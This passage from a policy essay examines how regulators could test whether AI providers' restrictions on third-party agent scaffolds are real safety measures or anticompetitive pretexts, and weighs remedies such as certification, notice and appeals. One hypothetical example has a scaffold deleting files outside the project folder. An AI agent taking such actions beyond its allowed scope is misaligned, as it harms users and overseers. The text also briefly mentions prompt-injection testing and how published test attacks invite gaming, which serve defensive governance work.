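At the second step, a provider can more easily justify a restriction that protects its own customers than one that protects strangers. Protecting customers counts because it makes the product better. But if a provider blocks a scaffold because criminals use it to send fraudulent messages, it is protecting people who are not its customers, and in the engineers' case the Supreme Court refused to weigh public safety against competition. The provider would have to argue that customers prefer a supplier whose models are hard to abuse. American law may therefore give too little weight to the best safety argument that providers have.

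In the EU, the authority first proves that the firm is dominant and that its conduct is abusive on its face. The firm must then raise any objective justification and support it with evidence, and the authority has to show why that evidence is not enough. In its 2009 enforcement guidance, the Commission accepts health and safety as possible reasons but adds, citing *Hilti*, that setting and enforcing safety standards is normally a job for public authorities. A firm can also plead efficiency, but it must show that the benefits come from the conduct, that no less restrictive conduct would produce them, that they outweigh the harm, and that effective competition survives.

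European and American law differ most over who must show whether a milder measure would have worked. Suppose Anthropic proved that OpenClaw users consumed six times as much computing as other subscribers. In Europe, Anthropic would also have to explain why lower usage limits for everyone would not have solved the problem. In the United States, the claimant would have to prove that lower limits would have worked, using records obtained from Anthropic during the lawsuit.

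Neither procedure reaches the question of justification unless someone first proves market power, and an American court may dismiss a plain refusal to deal before it hears any justification. But an authority that is only gathering information, or a regulator applying a neutrality rule, can ask the same questions about any restriction.

### Danger, effect and equal treatment

A provider's stated reason can be a pretext because it is false, or because it is true but doesn't explain the restriction the provider chose. The second is easier to prove because a regulator doesn't have to establish what an executive was thinking.

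A regulator should first ask the provider to describe the danger precisely enough that incidents can be counted. Instead of "unsafe usage", the provider could report that "the scaffold deleted files outside the project folder in 12 of 1,000 sessions". Incident reports from before the restriction would support the claim. The count can still mislead if the provider investigated third-party scaffolds more thoroughly than its own. A lack of incidents can also mislead, because a new danger has no record yet.

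Next, the regulator should find out whether the restriction reduces the danger, which depends on where the excluded users go. If OpenCode's users respond to a ban by switching to Claude Code and working exactly as before, the provider saves no computing capacity. If a third of them leave for another company, it saves about a third of the capacity they used, but a general price rise might have saved as much. The provider's billing records would show which of these happened. Comparing total usage before and after the ban would not be enough, since usage also changes when a new model comes out.

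The provider's own scaffold should then face the same test. A fair comparison uses the same model, tasks and permissions in both scaffolds, and needs more runs than most published studies have. If one scaffold acts unsafely in 10 percent of runs and another in 15 percent, a tester needs roughly 700 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a coding test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2 percent of tasks in OpenCode and 12 percent in Cursor. The test had only 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in OpenCode and six in Cursor. Both scaffolds are third-party products, so a rule that treats all third-party scaffolds alike would ignore any difference between them.

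A rule that applies to every scaffold can also favor the provider's own. For example, a provider could require diagnostic reports in a format that only its scaffold produces. Some differences in treatment are reasonable, though, because a provider can repair its own scaffold within hours but has to wait for outside developers to repair theirs.

### A less restrictive measure

A regulator should judge a restriction against alternatives that somebody already uses, because almost any restriction looks excessive if critics can invent the alternative afterwards. For disputes about cost, OpenAI's Agents API is one example. It lets customers run agents on the Codex scaffold, which OpenAI hosts, and OpenAI charges ordinary API rates for the model. Customers get no token discount for choosing OpenAI's scaffold, so a provider can evidently sell its own scaffold without giving it a price advantage.

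The provider should also produce its record of the alternatives it considered. If it tested a lower usage limit and the servers still failed at peak hours, that is good evidence for a stricter restriction. If nobody estimated the cost of an alternative until the lawyers asked, the provider may still have chosen well, but it will find that harder to show. A regulator also has to consider the cost of a milder measure. Reviewing each scaffold individually might protect users as well as a ban does but be too expensive for a provider with a small staff.

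### Timing and internal documents

If a restriction comes days after an accident or a competitor's launch, that event probably influenced the decision. But so much happens in the AI industry that many of these timings are coincidental. If competitors made a notable move every three weeks on average, at random, about half of all restrictions would fall within a week of one by chance.

OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries, published on 21 October 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell safety from pretext. Two earlier events offer only weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This might suggest a safety motive, but the incident concerned how OpenAI contains its own models during development, which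 approving routers would not improve. Someone who distrusts OpenAI could instead cite Stripe's announcement in August that it would buy OpenRouter, the best-known router, though nothing public connects the rule to Stripe.

Timing is more informative when the provider knew about the danger long before it acted. LinkedIn's staff had attended hiQ's conferences for two years before LinkedIn complained about privacy. A regulator can ask when the provider first learned of the danger and what has changed since.

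Internal documents can show why a provider imposed a restriction, but firms know that regulators read them. A manager who expects an investigation can write a memo about user safety, and a salesperson with no say in the decision can boast about crushing a competitor. Routine records such as error reports, capacity charts and pricing spreadsheets are harder to stage, because engineers and accountants need them for their work and most of them predate any dispute. If the safety team first heard about a restriction from the press release, its exclusion from the decision is better evidence of the motive than the manager's memo.

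Providers often have mixed motives, and these alone don't show whether a safety justification is a pretext. In *Microsoft*, the D.C. Circuit said it focused on the effect of conduct and considered intent only as a guide to the likely effect. European law does not require proof of intent either. A regulator can check how the provider treated someone who posed the same risk but did not compete with it. Anthropic's capacity argument for limiting OpenClaw would be much more believable if it had placed the same limits on a university's research scaffold that ran day and night, even if its executives also had other motives.

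### Whether an outsider can check

A provider will often say that its evidence is too sensitive to publish. That can be true, because attackers could use a list of detected attacks to work out which ones escaped detection, but outsiders could still check the evidence confidentially. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The arrangement includes a secure workspace on the company's premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a process for disputes. A similar team could examine the data behind a scaffold restriction and publish only its conclusion.

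An outside assessment can give false reassurance if the provider chooses the assessor and decides what the assessor may see. Assessors who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. In a scaffold dispute, the regulator should choose the assessor, and the scaffold's maker should have a chance to object to the method.

A provider should publish its testing method even if it keeps the data private. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments of leading models increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools, the scaffold used, the resources available and the checks on the results. A regulator could fairly ask for the same information from a provider that calls a competitor's scaffold dangerous.

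### The test applied to four restrictions

"Unsettled" in the table means that the public record does not contain the answer.

| Question | Windsurf cut-off, June 2025 | Block on scaffolds posing as Claude Code, January 2026 | Extra charge for OpenClaw, April 2026 | OpenAI's approval rule, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the danger named and documented? | Scarce capacity and a likely sale to OpenAI. No safety danger. Size of the shortage unsettled | Faults that Anthropic could not diagnose, and missing telemetry. How often they occurred is unsettled | Strain on capacity. OpenClaw's share of it is unsettled | Misuse hidden behind shared API keys. Outside studies found dishonest resellers, but did not examine routers like OpenRouter |
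| Does the restriction reduce it? | Only as far as users did not bring their own keys. Amount unsettled | Yes for false labels. Unsettled for faults | Probably, since API prices discourage heavy use. Amount unsettled | Probably among firms that apply. Little among illicit resellers |
| Does the provider's own scaffold meet the same standard? | Unsettled whether Anthropic also rationed Claude Code | Claude Code sent telemetry, but others could not qualify by sending it | No. Claude Code could still run for hours on a flat rate | Unsettled, since OpenAI has not published its standards |
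| Would a milder measure do? | Probably: longer notice, and a duty to keep Claude's output from OpenAI | Probably: admit scaffolds that identify themselves and send telemetry | Probably: limit continuous use in every scaffold | Possibly: compulsory user identifiers, with checks on intermediaries |
| What did it follow? | Reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf | Unsettled | OpenClaw's rapid growth, its creator's move to OpenAI, and Anthropic's release of a similar feature | A security incident of another kind, and Stripe's announcement about OpenRouter |
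| Do internal documents match the public reason? | Unsettled, though an executive openly gave a commercial reason | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Can an outsider verify the claim? | The motive, yes. The shortage, no | The false labels, yes. The faults, no | Not without usage records | Not yet |

Anthropic never claimed that Windsurf was dangerous, so the cut-off was not a safety pretext. Ramzanali and Rajan report that Anthropic's spokesperson spoke of "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", but Jared Kaplan's remarks pointed to Windsurf's expected sale to OpenAI. Anthropic's records of how it divided capacity in May and June 2025 would show how much the capacity shortage contributed. The shortage was a real reason if Anthropic cut several customers of similar size, but at most an excuse for the timing if it cut only Windsurf.

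Anthropic had a sound reason for the January block where it concerned false labels. The argument about faults needs numbers, which Anthropic could get by counting errors and support requests per thousand sessions in OpenCode and in Claude Code. If OpenCode's rates were several times higher, Anthropic would have grounds to keep it off subscriptions until the faults were fixed. If the rates were similar, only the telemetry argument would remain.

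On the public evidence, the April change is the best example of a provider facing a real problem that does not explain the measure it chose. Data on hourly usage by scaffold could change that judgement. Anthropic could defend treating OpenClaw users differently, at least until it had more chips, if they used several times as much capacity at peak hours as even the heaviest Claude Code users, but not if the two groups' usage overlapped.

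OpenAI's rule has the best-documented danger of the four. Its stated purpose, according to EconoTimes, is to keep safeguards consistent across the services through which people reach its models, which requires some control over those services. But the rule took effect too recently to judge. After a year, a regulator could compare the routers OpenAI approved with those it refused. If the refused routers had weaker safeguards, the rule would be working as OpenAI says. If they had similar safeguards but steered more customers to competitors' models, the safety reason would look like a pretext.

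### How an authority could impose a remedy

Ramzanali and Rajan list four ways to introduce neutrality among a provider's customers, which could also be used for narrower remedies. Congress could pass a law, the FTC could write a rule under its power over unfair methods of competition, a court could order it after an antitrust violation, or the companies could agree to it voluntarily. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a law. They expect an FTC rule to be challenged in court, and point out that antitrust lawsuits would have to deal with one provider at a time. They doubt companies will limit themselves without pressure.

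### Published technical requirements

A provider could publish what a scaffold must do to connect, much as the FCC did for telephones. It might require the scaffold to identify itself honestly, ask before deleting files, and keep a record of tool calls. Publishing such requirements would have answered most of the January complaint. OpenAI's usage policies already take a small step in this direction by listing what the company considers when it weighs exceptions to its usual prohibitions: the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. OpenAI could publish a similar list for intermediaries, with more detail about the safeguards.

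Published requirements need terms that mean the same thing to everyone. One company's "sandbox" may block all network access, while another's blocks only some of it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* proposes a common set of scaffold components, defined by what they do, so that people can describe different products in the same words. It deliberately leaves the design to each maker. This approach also makes sense for a regulator, because a rule that required one particular design would probably require the one the provider already uses.

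Requirements can instead specify results. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, suggests measuring the share of prompt-injection attacks that an agent blocks and how reliably people can interrupt it. These numbers depend heavily on which attacks the tester tries. Makers will prepare for exactly those attacks if the tester publishes them, but if they stay secret, a maker that fails may not know what to fix.

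Attackers can read published requirements too, so the thresholds for flagging suspicious traffic would have to stay confidential. The requirements also go out of date, so a provider would need to be able to add one quickly after a new kind of attack.

### Certification by an independent body

Certification would let an independent body, rather than the provider, assess scaffolds. No such body is known to certify scaffolds for model access, but researchers have proposed schemes for agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a developer submit a working agent to a government agency or nonprofit, along with an argument that the agent never acts more independently than a stated level. The body would run its own private tests, then issue a certificate for that level or ask for changes. The certificate would set a limit on how much the agent does by itself, but would not establish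 that the agent is safe. A provider could use these certificates to offer easier terms to scaffolds that always wait for a person's consent than to those that run overnight.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) presents an economic model in which an online platform may not arbitrarily exclude a user's authorised agent once the agent meets a certification standard. The same rule would suit model providers, although the paper applies it to agents acting for users on someone else's platform. A certified scaffold would have a presumptive right to connect, and the provider would need specific evidence to refuse it.

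The difficulty is keeping certificates current. A body that covered ten scaffolds and five models would have 50 combinations to test. If each combination changed once a month, it would run 600 tests a year, or 420,000 runs at 700 runs per test. It could test less after small updates, but it would have to decide which updates are small. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that there is still no formal procedure for renewing certificates, revoking them in an emergency or handling the grace period while one is suspended. It suggests that such a procedure should guarantee that a repaired agent can always regain its certificate and that nobody can make new contracts with an agent whose certificate has been revoked.

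*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any method that certifies agents by listing them one after another, and never lists a dangerous one, misses some safe agent. For each such method, the proof constructs an agent that is never certified even though it makes the same safe request whatever it is given. Because the result covers every possible program and the missed agent is built specially to escape the method, it does not show that ordinary scaffolds would have trouble getting certified. A maker can also rewrite a scaffold in a form that the method handles. Still, failure to get a certificate is not proof of danger, so a regulator should provide another route to approval.

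Small makers would find certification hardest to afford. A volunteer project like OpenCode in its early days could hardly pay for thousands of test runs every month. Public funding or a free basic certificate would help, as would letting uncertified scaffolds connect under tighter limits.

### Equal metered pricing

If a provider charged the same price per token in every scaffold, it would have no cost-based reason to exclude any of them. OpenAI's Agents API already works this way for business customers. Applying this rule strictly to subscribers, though, would abolish their flat rate. The heavy user in the earlier example would pay $1,000 for work that now costs $200 in Claude Code.

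A milder version would keep subscriptions but measure the allowance in tokens and let subscribers use it with any scaffold. That preserves the discount and treats scaffolds equally. The provider would probably also raise the plan's price or shrink the allowance, because it could no longer count on most subscribers to leave much of their allowance unused. Light users would pay for some of the extra consumption. Either version helps only if the dispute is really about cost or capacity.

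### Notice and appeals

Notice would have helped Windsurf more than any other remedy, since its main problem was finding other capacity within days. OpenAI gave intermediaries 30 days between publishing its approval rule and enforcing it, and Meta gave existing AI assistants on WhatsApp three months. Three months' notice seems reasonable for a restriction with a commercial reason, but it costs the provider money. At the prices in the earlier example, if Anthropic had allowed three more months of flat-rate access in April, each heavy OpenClaw user could have consumed $2,400 worth of tokens beyond the price of the plan, although serving them would have cost Anthropic less than that. Some users would also have used as much as they could before the deadline.

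Advance notice makes no sense when the danger is immediate, because an attacker would learn how much time they have left to act. The exception to the notice requirement should be narrow enough that a provider can't call every capacity problem an emergency.

An appeal corrects mistakes about individual scaffolds, such as the accounts that Anthropic's filters banned by accident. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. An independent reviewer could check whether that belief was reasonable, while OpenAI's own appeals staff may find it awkward to tell colleagues that it was not. Reviewers would need to see confidential evidence and give honest developers a useful explanation without teaching dishonest ones how to avoid detection. Reviews would also be slow, so a developer that loses access while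 it waits may win its appeal after its users have left.

### Restrictions that expire unless renewed

The hardest case is when a provider sees a serious danger but has no time to prove it. Requiring a regulator's permission first could leave an agent sending malicious requests for days. A temporary restriction lets the provider act at once and supply the evidence afterwards. This follows the reasoning in *Jerrold*, where the court accepted a justification while the technology was new but not later.

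A workable rule might let a provider block a scaffold immediately if it told the maker why within a day. The block would end after 60 days unless the provider gave the regulator evidence that the danger continued and that no milder measure had worked. A second renewal would require an outside assessor to confirm both points. Even a temporary block can do lasting damage, since 60 days is longer than Windsurf's paying users were without Claude. The regulator would therefore need the power to lift a block sooner if the provider's evidence looked weak from the start.

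The European Commission has that power over dominant firms through interim measures. If a firm ignores such an order, the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the firm's average daily turnover to the main fine. Fideres, an economic consultancy, argues that competition authorities should bring cases early and use interim measures in AI markets, because exclusion can succeed before anyone has proved it. Fideres is right about speed, but acting early increases the chance of a mistake. An authority that forces a provider to readmit a scaffold on incomplete evidence may be wrong about the danger, as the provider may have been when it blocked the scaffold.

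Renewal can also turn into a formality. If the regulator lacks the staff to read the evidence, providers will send the same file every 60 days and temporary restrictions will become permanent. The regulator could make this harder by raising the standard of proof at each renewal and publishing how many requests it refuses.
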